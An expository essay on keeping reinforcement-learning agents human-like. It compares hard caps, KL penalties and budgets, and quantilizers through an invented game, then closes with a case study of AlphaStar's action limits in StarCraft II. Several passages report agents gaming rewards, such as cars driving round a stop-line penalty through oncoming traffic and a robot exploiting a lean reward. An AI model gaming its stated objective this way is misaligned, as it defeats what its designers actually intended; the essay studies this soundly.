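# Hard caps and distribution matching as ways to keep AI agents human-like

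## Two ways to hold an agent to human limits

A human-like agent is a computer program that carries out a task much as a person would, rather than merely reaching the same result. Programs that learn from a score often don't do this. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which successful agents shook, spun round and moved jerkily, so observers could easily tell them from human players. Designers have two main remedies. They can set a fixed limit that the agent may never exceed, or they can record what people do and penalize the agent for departing from it.

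Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Agents often train by self-play, in which the opponents or other road users are copies of the agent. The copies improve along with the agent, so it can progress from random moves to expert ones without any human examples.

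An agent can satisfy a simple reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cars trained in self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The cars reached their destinations but drove very fast, taking 38 steps on average, or about four seconds, compared with 64 steps for cars that were also held close to human driving data. They hurried because reinforcement learning typically discounts later rewards, so a point earned after four seconds counts for more than one earned after six. A human driver aims to arrive on time and has no reason to save every possible second.

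Either a speed limit or recordings of human drivers might fix this. The better choice depends on why people wanted human-like driving.

### Why designers want human-like behaviour

One reason to hold an agent to human limits is fair competition. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a match between a person and a program can be unfair, including differences in the information each side receives and in how fast and precisely each can act. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. In practice, designers remove the largest advantages. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose decisions took effect after an average delay of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professional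 players. Three versions of the agent, with aggressive, balanced and defensive styles, won 92%, 42% and 50% of their games against professionals. The delay removed the agent's advantage in reaction time but did not limit its style or strength, and a fair contest does not require such limits.

Coordinating with human drivers takes more than hard caps. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, an agent that learns only to reach a destination safely may drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, and it could do so at a modest speed. Other drivers rely on conventions, and a designer would struggle to write all of them down as limits. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore sets two goals for the agent, to navigate effectively and to drive like a human.

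A simulation of people should include their mistakes. *CogniPlay* (2025), a proposal for a human-like player of many different games, mentions automated playtesting of early prototypes as one use. A playtester that never blunders would give a game's designer a poor idea of how people will fare. When the goal is safety, human mistakes are a drawback. In driving experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, the model that most resembled recorded traffic caused more collisions than self-play cars held close to a small sample of human driving, even though it had learned from far more human data.

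Predictability is another separate aim. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats surprise as a violation of what one road user expects of another, and proposes ways to measure it for developing automated vehicles. An agent that reproduced the full range of human driving, including how people drive on bad days, would be realistic in simulation but rather unpredictable to other road users. A designer aiming for predictability may well want less variation than people show.

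### A cap on a quantity, or a distribution to match

A hard cap is a fixed numerical limit on a measured quantity, such as actions per minute. The survey *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives reaction delays and limits on movement speed as typical examples. The agent may act freely within the limit but cannot violate it, however large the reward.

Distribution matching starts from a record of human behaviour and penalises the agent for differing from it. In the most common version, designers first use behavioural cloning to train a policy that predicts the action a human took in each recorded situation, then freeze that policy as an anchor. As the agent trains, it loses reward according to the KL divergence between its policy and the anchor, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so that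 choice changes which differences the agent is penalised for. A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay close to the anchor.

Adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from recorded human behaviour, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. It does not measure the agent's distance from an anchor policy.

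The two families overlap in some cases. Guo and colleagues divide the field into handcrafted constraints and learning from human data, and their handcrafted group includes soft penalties, which discourage actions such as spinning without forbidding them. Their own method imposes a hard restriction based on human data. It cuts human demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door or hammering a nail into short sequences of movement, distils these into a limited set, and lets the agent choose only from that set. In a test, human judges struggled to tell the resulting agents from human demonstrators.

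### Impossible behaviour and unusual behaviour

Designers need different tools to prevent behavior that no human could produce and behavior that humans seldom produce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) encountered both problems in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, in which they trained cars in self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Early versions took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could hold, so the researchers limited every vehicle's grip, using physics to set the cap. They drew a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. Whenever a maneuver required more acceleration than that friction allowed, the simulator limited the acceleration and the car ran wide.

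The finished policies still drove farther than people. On a benchmark that sets the recorded human driver's progress along the route at 100%, the two policies scored 162% and 207%. Measured by total distance driven, they exceeded human drivers by 20% and 37%. Such driving is physically possible, but people don't usually drive that way.

Rare behaviour can also be excellent. Canaan and colleagues recall the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game and Lee's 78th in another became famous. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing either one at close to one in ten million, yet Lee played one of them. There is no reason to forbid such moves in a fair contest, but an agent meant to imitate ordinary players should almost never make them.

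A hard cap is a poor way to represent how rarely people do something. If a designer caps speed at the fastest in the human data, the agent can drive that fast all the time, but if the cap is the average, many of the recorded drivers would break it. A cap also limits only the quantity it is set on. OpenAI gave its agents for the team game Dota 2 a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. Canaan and colleagues report that the AI researcher Mike Cook still saw the agents interrupt spells and coordinate powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans.

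A penalty can directly reflect how rare an action is. In one common form, the penalty is larger for actions that people take less often. It is harder to learn from data which actions are impossible, because an action may be missing either because nobody can do it or because nobody happened to. The data also contains errors. On the benchmark that Sisask and colleagues used, the recorded human trajectories failed a test of physical feasibility in 4.33% of cases, compared with 0.10% for the trained policies. The human failures presumably came from small errors in measuring the drivers' positions.

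### Three kinds of human variation

Human behaviour varies for several reasons. One is that the same person behaves differently from moment to moment. *Temporal Structure in Sensorimotor Variability* illustrates this with a participant whose reaction times fluctuated widely over 1,000 trials of a simple task. Vaughan and Birney (2023), in *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise*, review research that found reaction times vary within one person roughly as much as between people. For more complex tasks, such as vocabulary and inductive reasoning, variation within a person was typically about half that between people.

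People also differ in how consistently they behave. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) compares how much each driver's own style varied. Most of the mild drivers were consistent, while the drivers who varied most were classed as normal or dynamic.

Finally, the same person behaves differently in different situations. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*, cite a study in which 65% of drivers followed the car ahead in significantly different ways when speeding up and when slowing down. Researchers often group such differences with random fluctuation as variation within a person. The two need separating here because a policy that can observe the situation can respond to it, so there is no need to treat the response as noise.

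Braking times show how easily a driver's choice can be mistaken for a physical limit. Drivers who are farther from a traffic signal take longer to brake, and *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) suggests that they probably choose to wait. A designer who treated those times as reflexes would set the agent's reaction limit far too slow. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* raises a more basic problem, which is that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to start timing a reaction.

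Averaging over people causes a different problem. Suppose half the drivers in a data set always brake early and half always brake late. A cloned policy that cannot distinguish between the drivers will learn that each choice has a probability of one half. It may then sample again at each junction, braking early at one and late at the next. This matches the overall frequencies, but no driver in the data behaves that way.

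In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tried to build variation into hard limits. Their agents land a spacecraft in a simple video game, under limits taken from published measurements of human physiology. The agents perceive and act after a delay of about 140 to 190 milliseconds, must pause before starting another action, must hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds, and cannot detect small changes in speed or tilt. The researchers gave each agent its own average delays and perceptual sensitivity to represent differences between people. They also drew new delays whenever an agent began a new input to represent fluctuation within a person.

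For comparison, twenty people from the researchers' department and circle of colleagues played the game for the first time. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second. Unconstrained agents pressed them 6.12 times a second, a rate no human player could sustain, and the limits reduced this to 1.62. Across 22 features of play, the limited agents were closer to the human players than the unconstrained agents were, but their distance from the humans was still about three and a half times the distance between two halves of the human group. Because so few people played, the ranking of the two kinds of agent is more reliable than the measured distances.

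The limited agents did not reproduce the variation between players. People held the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 171 between players, while the limited agents averaged 353 with a standard deviation of 49. The limits also made the agents less human-like on some features. People and unconstrained agents both left all the controls alone 45% of the time, but the limited agents did so only 31% of the time. Physiology is useful for estimating how quickly a person can act, but much less useful for estimating how often a person will do nothing.

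### Three questions about any constraint

Reaction delays and penalties toward recorded driving may look hard to compare, but the same three questions apply to both.

The exact wording of a constraint matters because an agent learns from the quantity its designers measured, whatever they intended. Sisask and colleagues penalized their cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane.

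A constraint can preserve the variation among humans, flatten it, or blend several people's behavior into one erratic driver. Some designers restore variety by hand. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated car its own randomly drawn reward weights, so that some drove cautiously and others aggressively. Simmons and colleagues object to shaping rewards to force diversity because they think it encodes the designer's own idea of how people differ.

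Every constraint has a reference human, which is the person, group or idealised model whose behaviour defines what counts as human-like. For the fighting-game agent, the reference was professionals. Simmons and colleagues took their limits from physiology and judged the outcome against beginners. Using a large data set still involves choosing a reference. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) draws all its games from the website Lichess, and its authors caution that their results describe models fitted to those games and that people may play differently on another site or over a physical board.

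## One set of human data under caps and penalties

In an invented game, a designer has recorded how fast people act in short bursts. They play 30% of bursts at 200 actions a minute, 45% at 300, 20% at 400, 4.5% at 500 and 0.5% at 600. The agent earns no points for a burst at 200 and one more point for each extra 100 actions a minute, so a burst at 600 earns four. People average 300.5 actions a minute and would earn about one point a burst under the same scoring.

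This example is simpler than a real game, which has many situations and more complicated rewards, so we can work out exactly what an ideal agent would do under each constraint. The record pools all the players, so none of the constraints below depends on whether the bursts at 600 come from a few very fast players or from everyone now and then.

### What the agent does under a cap

A cap of 600 allows every speed people use. The agent earns the most at 600, so it plays at 600 in every burst, while people do so in 0.5% of bursts. If the designer lowers the cap to 400, the agent plays at 400 in every burst. It looks more ordinary because people choose that speed in 20% of bursts, but the cap now rules out the 5% of human bursts that are faster. Wherever the designer sets the cap, the agent always plays at the cap, so its speed never varies.

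Capping the average does not help much. An agent held to the human average of 300.5 could play 600 in about a quarter of its bursts and 200 in the rest. It would score exactly as well as an agent that copied the human distribution, because the reward depends only on average speed.

### The best policy under a reverse-KL penalty

Write τ(a) for the probability that a human plays speed a, and π(a) for the agent's probability. The reverse KL divergence is

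D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the five speeds and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. A speed adds most to the sum when the agent plays it often and people rarely do. The agent that always plays 600 has a divergence of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats, and the one that always plays 400 has 1.6.

An agent that always played 300, the most common human speed, would still be 0.80 nats from the human distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. One rewards actions that are common under the reference policy, and the other rewards entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's choices are. An agent that always plays 300 does well on the first part but is still penalised because its choices have no entropy.

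Suppose the agent maximises its average reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ is the penalty weight. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one speed to another cannot improve the total. A little more probability on speed a brings in reward r(a) and adds λ · (ln(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1) to the penalty. The difference between the two must therefore be the same for every speed, and solving for π gives

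π(a) = τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls this solution well known and credits papers going back to 2010.

At λ = 1, the exponential multiplies the five human probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39, 20.1 and 54.6. Dividing each product by their sum, 4.18, gives the agent's policy. The same calculation at two other weights gives very different agents.

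| Actions a minute | Humans | λ = 5 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 24.2% | 7.2% | 0.0006% |
| 300 | 45% | 44.3% | 29.3% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 20% | 24.0% | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 84.8% |
| Average speed | 300.5 | 315.8 | 391.1 | 583.6 |
| D(π‖τ), nats | 0 | 0.016 | 0.48 | 4.5 |

At λ = 5 the agent is hard to tell from a person. At λ = 1 it still spends most of its time at ordinary speeds, but it is thirteen times as likely as a person to play at 600. At λ = 0.25 it behaves much like the agent capped at 600.

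The shares change quickly because the penalised agent's odds depend exponentially on 1/λ. People play 500 nine times as often as 600. Each step up in speed is worth one point, so the agent multiplies the human odds of 600 against 500 by exp(1/λ). That factor is 1.2 at λ = 5, 2.7 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 0.25. If two speeds earned the same reward, the agent would play them in the human ratio at every value of λ.

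*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that this optimum is unique and gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy abandons all but a few of its options. However, some of these probabilities can be very small. At λ = 0.25 the agent plays 200 about six times in a million bursts, while people play it three times in ten. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage of different options depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. With the weak penalties common in language-model training, the best possible policy tends to concentrate on one option.

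### Penalties and budgets

A designer could instead set a KL budget, which forbids any policy whose divergence exceeds a fixed number of nats. For reverse KL, a budget and a penalty lead to the same policies, even though a budget looks more like a hard cap.

An identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this easy to check. Let π be the best policy under a penalty of weight λ, and let p be any other policy. Rearranged, the identity reads

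(average reward of p) − (average reward of π) = λ · [D(p‖τ) − D(π‖τ) − D(p‖π)].

If a designer sets a budget of 0.48 nats, equal to the λ = 1 agent's divergence from humans, then D(p‖τ) is no larger than D(π‖τ) for any policy p within the budget, so the first two terms in the bracket add up to zero or less. The last term subtracts a positive amount unless p and π are identical. Every other policy within the budget therefore earns less than π, and the budgeted agent plays 600 in 6.5% of bursts, as the penalised one does.

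In this game, every budget between zero and 5.3 nats matches one penalty weight. A budget of 5.3 nats or more has no effect, because even an agent that always plays 600 stays within it.

If the designer doubles all the rewards under a penalty and leaves λ at 1, the agent behaves as it would have at λ = 0.5 with the original rewards. Its share at 600 rises from 6.5% to 31%, and its divergence rises from 0.48 to 2.0 nats. Under a budget of 0.48 nats, doubling the rewards doesn't change the agent's behavior. A budget therefore makes it easier to keep the agent's divergence steady while the designer is still adjusting the reward.

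A penalty works better when there is little to gain. If an extra 100 actions were worth only a hundredth of a point, the penalised agent at λ = 1 would play 600 about 0.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as people do. The budgeted agent would still depart from human behaviour by its full 0.48 nats, for a hundredth of the benefit.

A designer who sets a penalty can also calculate in advance a limit on how far the agent will diverge from the human distribution. The agent could always copy that distribution and incur no penalty, so it never accepts a penalty larger than the reward it gains by diverging. Rewards here span four points, which means the divergence cannot exceed 4/λ nats. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, prove a similar bound for a game-playing algorithm. Such bounds can be loose. At λ = 1, the limit here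 is 4 nats, but the agent's actual divergence is 0.48.

### Reversing the order of the divergence

The forward KL divergence puts the human distribution first:

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a)/π(a)).

Now the human probabilities weight the sum, so a speed adds most when people play it often and the agent seldom does.

The derivation starts in the same way. A little more probability on speed a brings in reward r(a) and reduces the penalty by λ · τ(a)/π(a). At the best policy the sum of the two is equal for every speed. Calling that common value ν gives

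π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (ν − r(a)).

The value of ν must make the probabilities sum to one, and there is no simple formula for it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) shows that ν lies between two limits that are easy to calculate, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. For the invented game at λ = 1, the limits are 4.005 and 5, and ν is 4.008.

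The value of ν is barely above 4, the reward for playing 600. Dividing by this tiny difference gives 600 a 63% share of all bursts. The agent plays 500 in 4.5% of bursts, 400 in 10%, 300 in 15% and 200 in 7.5%. It behaves rather like a person who lets a machine play most of the bursts.

The same weight may not penalize both agents equally strongly, so it is fairer to compare them at the same average speed. Raising the forward-KL weight to about 2.14 brings that agent's average down to 391 actions a minute, the same as the reverse-KL agent's at λ = 1. The forward-KL agent still plays at 600 actions a minute in 23% of bursts, compared with 6.5% for the reverse-KL agent.

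GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual rule of thumb about KL divergence does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning, where the agent balances the divergence against a reward. The rule is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and settles on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and spreads over all of it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on how much the forward-KL optimum can spread. Under this limit, the combined share of all options except the best-rewarded one is at most λ times their combined human share, divided by the best option's lead in reward over the next best. At λ = 0.25 the invented agent must therefore play 600 at least 75% of the time, and the exact figure is 91%.

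The rule is still partly true. With λ = 0.25, the forward-KL agent plays 200 in 1.9% of its bursts, while the reverse-KL agent almost never does. Forward KL keeps common human behaviour from disappearing but does little to stop the agent from overusing a rare action with a high reward.

With a strong penalty, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters. At λ = 5, the forward-KL agent plays 600 in 1.2% of bursts and the reverse-KL agent in 0.9%. Jacob and colleagues used reverse KL in the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go they used forward KL, which is implicit in a standard search method. They report that, for their purposes, the exact form mattered less than doing some reasonable regularised search. This is useful practical evidence, but relying on it would be unwise where rare actions bring large rewards.

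These formulas describe ideal agents, and a trained network may not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers networks that cannot represent the ideal policy. When the penalty is weak, training these networks favours reachable policies with higher reward, even if they cover much less of the reference behaviour.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related problem in language models trained with a reverse-KL penalty. Increasing the penalty's weight sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. The paper attributes this to the models dropping some of the reference model's ways of reasoning. The ideal agent in the invented game has no such gap, with a reverse divergence of 0.016 nats and a forward divergence of 0.015 at λ = 5. The gap in the language models may therefore come more from how networks train than from the penalty itself.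 Either way, a designer who measures only the divergence used in training could fail to notice that a model has dropped some ways of reasoning.

### Actions that no human takes

So far the agent could choose only speeds that people reach. Suppose the game also allows 700 actions a minute, a speed nobody in the record reaches. An agent copies people in 95% of its bursts and plays at 700 actions a minute in the other 5%.

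Forward KL gives this almost no penalty. The agent's probability for each human speed is 0.95 times the human probability, so every logarithm in the sum is ln(1/0.95), and the divergence is about 0.05 nats. The new speed adds nothing because its human probability is zero. Under reverse KL, the divergence is infinite because the sum includes ln(0.05/0).

An agent trained for reward would play 700 in far more than 5% of bursts, because 700 earns it five points. The best policy under forward KL at λ = 1 plays 700 in 73% of bursts and splits the remaining 27% among the five human speeds. The reverse-KL agent never plays 700, whatever the reward.

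The result is reversed when the agent leaves out something people do. An agent that copies people but never goes above 400 again has a reverse divergence of about 0.05 nats, but its forward divergence is infinite. A cap at 400 would therefore make every possible policy infinitely bad under a forward-KL penalty, unless the designer first removed the faster bursts from the human data. A cap at 600 avoids this problem and rules out speeds above the human range, which forward KL does not.

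Published systems use both forward and reverse KL. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* penalises forward KL toward human driving. Its simulated cars choose from a fixed menu of 651 combinations of steering and acceleration, which puts a hard cap of 4 metres per second squared on acceleration in either direction. The penalty alone might let a car accelerate harder. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) penalises reverse KL toward a driving model trained on human data.

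Some designers want the freedom that forward KL allows. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares forward and reverse KL in training language models to reason, using a rough reference distribution derived from the model's own current policy. Forward KL performed much better, which the paper attributes to its penalising the model only for completely discarding plausible options and otherwise letting it explore. But an agent that has to stay human-like must be kept from exploring beyond the reference.

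The infinite penalty under reverse KL also requires a human probability of exactly zero. Neural networks used as anchor policies tend to give every available action at least a little probability. If the anchor gave 700 a probability of one in a million, playing it in 5% of bursts would incur a penalty of 0.49 nats. That is nearly ten times the forward-KL figure, but it no longer rules the action out, so an error in the anchor can allow behaviour no human has shown.

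### Quantilizers

A budget on KL divergence limits an average over all the agent's actions, so the agent can overuse one rare action if it behaves normally the rest of the time. In the last example, it plays 700 at 50,000 times the anchor's rate with a KL divergence of about half a nat. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 paper, limits each action separately.

Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned with safety rather than resemblance to people. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market. The program ignores whether it causes a crash because its stated goal doesn't mention crashes, though its operators care about them.

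A quantilizer ranks actions by reward, keeps the top fraction q of human behaviour, and samples from that part in the human proportions. In the invented game, the top 5% consists of all the bursts at 500 and 600. People play 500 nine times as often as 600, so a quantilizer with q = 5% plays 500 nine times in ten and 600 once in ten. Both shares are 20 times the human ones, which is the limit for this q, because a quantilizer never multiplies a human probability by more than 1/q. With q = 100% it imitates people, and when q is close to zero it always plays 600.

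The limit of 20 also bounds harm that the designer forgot to measure, and the bound is low if people cause little of that harm. Suppose some bursts do hidden harm, which averages 0.01 points a burst in human play. If no burst has a hidden benefit, the quantilizer's hidden harm averages at most 20 times that, or 0.2 points a burst, whichever speeds are harmful.

This quantilizer diverges from human play by ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. A KL budget of the same size would let an agent play at 600 actions a minute in 52% of bursts, 104 times as often as humans do. The budgeted agent would average 537 actions a minute to the quantilizer's 510, but the designer would have a much weaker guarantee about hidden harms.

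The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains one of Taylor's results, that if a designer limits how far an agent may multiply any human probability, quantilizing earns the most reward possible within that limit. KL penalties likewise earn the most reward possible within a limit on KL. The difference is clearest when all the agents have the same average speed, 391 actions a minute. A quantilizer reaches that average with q of about 33.5%.

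| | Humans | Reverse KL, λ = 1 | Forward KL, λ = 2.14 | Quantilizer, q = 33.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 300 | 45% | 29.3% | 31.6% | 25.4% |
| 400 | 20% | 35.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| Reverse KL, nats | 0 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Forward KL, nats | 0 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Infinite |
| Largest multiple of a human probability | 1 | 13 | 45 | 3 |

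All three agents earn the same reward, and each is closest to humans on the measure its designer chose to limit. The quantilizer almost never plays faster than people plausibly would. But it also never plays at 200, which people do in 30% of bursts, so anyone who watched it for long could tell it was not a typical player.

Taylor's guarantee depends on what the designer failed to measure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance when the unmeasured effects are limited in how good they can be but not in how bad. If they are limited only in how bad they can be, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If they are unlimited in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

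Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, although its real task was to keep moving without falling. The pure optimisers scored well on the stated rewards but badly on the real tasks, and the quantilizers did better in all three. A quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at a car-driving task and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee did not strictly cover the trained quantilizers, because they only approximated the ideal ones and learned from a sample of human play.

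A quantilizer also needs variation among the human actions it chooses from. Suppose a very accurate model predicted that a particular player would play at 300 in a given situation with 99% probability. Even if the remaining 1% were all faster, 300 would still make up four-fifths of the top 5%, and the quantilizer could hardly improve on the player. Pooling many players adds variation, but much of it is differences between players, so the top 5% may come mostly from the fastest few.

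## AlphaStar's action limits in StarCraft II

StarCraft II, a strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, is a close real counterpart to the invented game. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, so a player who gives orders faster has an advantage. Players measure this speed in actions per minute (APM). *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a test for reinforcement learning, reported that humans typically play at 30 to 300 APM and that professionals often spike above 500. Its agents acted on every eighth frame, or about 180 APM, which the paper described as reasonable for an intermediate player.

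Programs can act much faster than people. AlphaStar, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first program to beat professional players at StarCraft II. Most earlier programs controlled every unit separately and kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute (APM), according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the system's first wins. In the thesis *AlphaStar* (2020), Choi, one of the system's developers, argues that changing how a player interacts with a game distorts the game itself. For instance, chess at one microsecond a move would leave almost no time for planning and would mostly test how efficient the program's code was.

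### The first limits

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, and a week later it won all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, and these matches used Protoss. MaNa specialised in Protoss, but TLO normally played another race. DeepMind announced the results in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar in one more game.

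In its announcement, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute across the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar owed its success to better decisions, not to faster clicking, quicker reactions or direct access to the game's data. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

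Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, stated the limits while answering questions from the public the day after the broadcast. The limits applied over four lengths of time.

| Period | Limit in APM | Actions in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

If AlphaStar issued more actions than its limits allowed, the system dropped the excess. Vinyals said the limits came from human statistics and that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard.

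If limits like these apply to every stretch of five seconds, 15 seconds and so on, they form a rolling-window cap, which limits the total number of actions in each window but lets the agent choose when to act. Suppose an agent has been playing steadily at 180 APM, or three actions a second, when a battle starts. It used 75 actions in the 25 seconds before the battle, so a burst of 50 brings its 30-second total to 125, well below the limit of 160. It can therefore play the first five seconds of the battle at the full 600 APM. The longer windows would restrict that burst only if the agent had been playing at more than 264 APM beforehand.

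A longer burst requires pauses before and after it. Ten seconds at 600 APM takes 100 actions, the whole allowance for 15 seconds, so the agent would have to do nothing for five seconds on either side of the burst. AlphaStar could learn to wait like this because each of its actions included a choice of how long to pause before the next one. As in the invented game, an agent trained to win has every reason to use all that a cap allows, but AlphaStar could also choose to use the extra speed when it would help most.

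The cap did not stop the agent from bunching its actions together within a five-second period. The game's clock advances every 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted on every step would use its 50 actions in two and a quarter seconds, at about 1,330 APM. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) reports that AlphaStar's peaks sometimes reached 900 and even 1,500 APM. These figures are partly due to how the game counts actions. Vinyals explained that the on-screen counter multiplies some actions, while DeepMind's limits applied to the agent's own actions.

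### What the replays showed

DeepMind released replays of the matches, which list each player's commands, so outsiders could check how the players had used their actions. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, made the most careful check in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). Korzekwa began with the second game against MaNa, in which AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 APM to MaNa's 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 APM to his 615).

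MaNa and AlphaStar reached their peak actions per minute (APM) with different kinds of commands. MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when he used keyboard shortcuts to switch back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without ordering either to do anything. Korzekwa suggested that he might have been warming up his fingers. To see how much such actions matter, Korzekwa played the game's built-in opponent twice, once normally and once adding many pointless commands, though he did not try to keep this up during combat. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he did about equally well in both games. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably won it the game, when it kept its units bunched together and out of vulnerable positions, picked off MaNa's weakest units first, and used a special ability to lift others off the ground.

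To find out how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally quick professionals, then collected tournament replays of their games. He analyzed fifteen replays. For each player, he recorded the three highest peaks in speed, averaged over five seconds, and judged whether the player was mainly fighting during each one. He also recorded two to four other stretches of combat per player.

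The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350, with a few much higher readings. Those high readings tended to include actions other than fighting. In one ten-second stretch at 600 APM, the top player Serral issued long runs of the same order to produce units, which a player can do by holding down a key. Leaving such actions aside, Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat.

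In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. Its lowest peak in a game it won was just under 500 APM. One professional won a tournament game with a peak of only 215 APM in the combat stretches Korzekwa measured.

Korzekwa listed several weaknesses in this analysis. He judged by eye what counted as combat and did not consider himself an expert on the game. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters because each measurement covered only five seconds, a rather arbitrary length. He also relied on a small number of people to name the fast players, but this probably raised the human figures, so it is unlikely to have produced the gap. Errors in judging combat could have moved the results either way.

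Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he considered this harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics did. Answering questions after the broadcast, MaNa said that AlphaStar's best quality was its control of units and that it won because of its mechanics.

### What the cap did not measure

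Effective actions per minute, or EPM, counts only the commands that do something, leaving out needless repeats. In two practice games, Korzekwa played about as well at 50 APM as he did at 130 APM with pointless commands added. A program held to 130 APM that wasted no commands could have given 2.6 times as many useful orders as he did. People's APM includes a good deal of this padding, so any cap taken from raw human statistics is looser for a program than it appears, even if the statistics are accurate.

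AlphaStar also had an advantage in accuracy. A human player has to move a mouse to the right spot, and the hardest orders in a battle require selecting single units from a moving crowd. AlphaStar sent coordinates and unit numbers directly to the game, so it could not misclick or press the wrong key, and its accuracy did not drop during fast bursts of actions.

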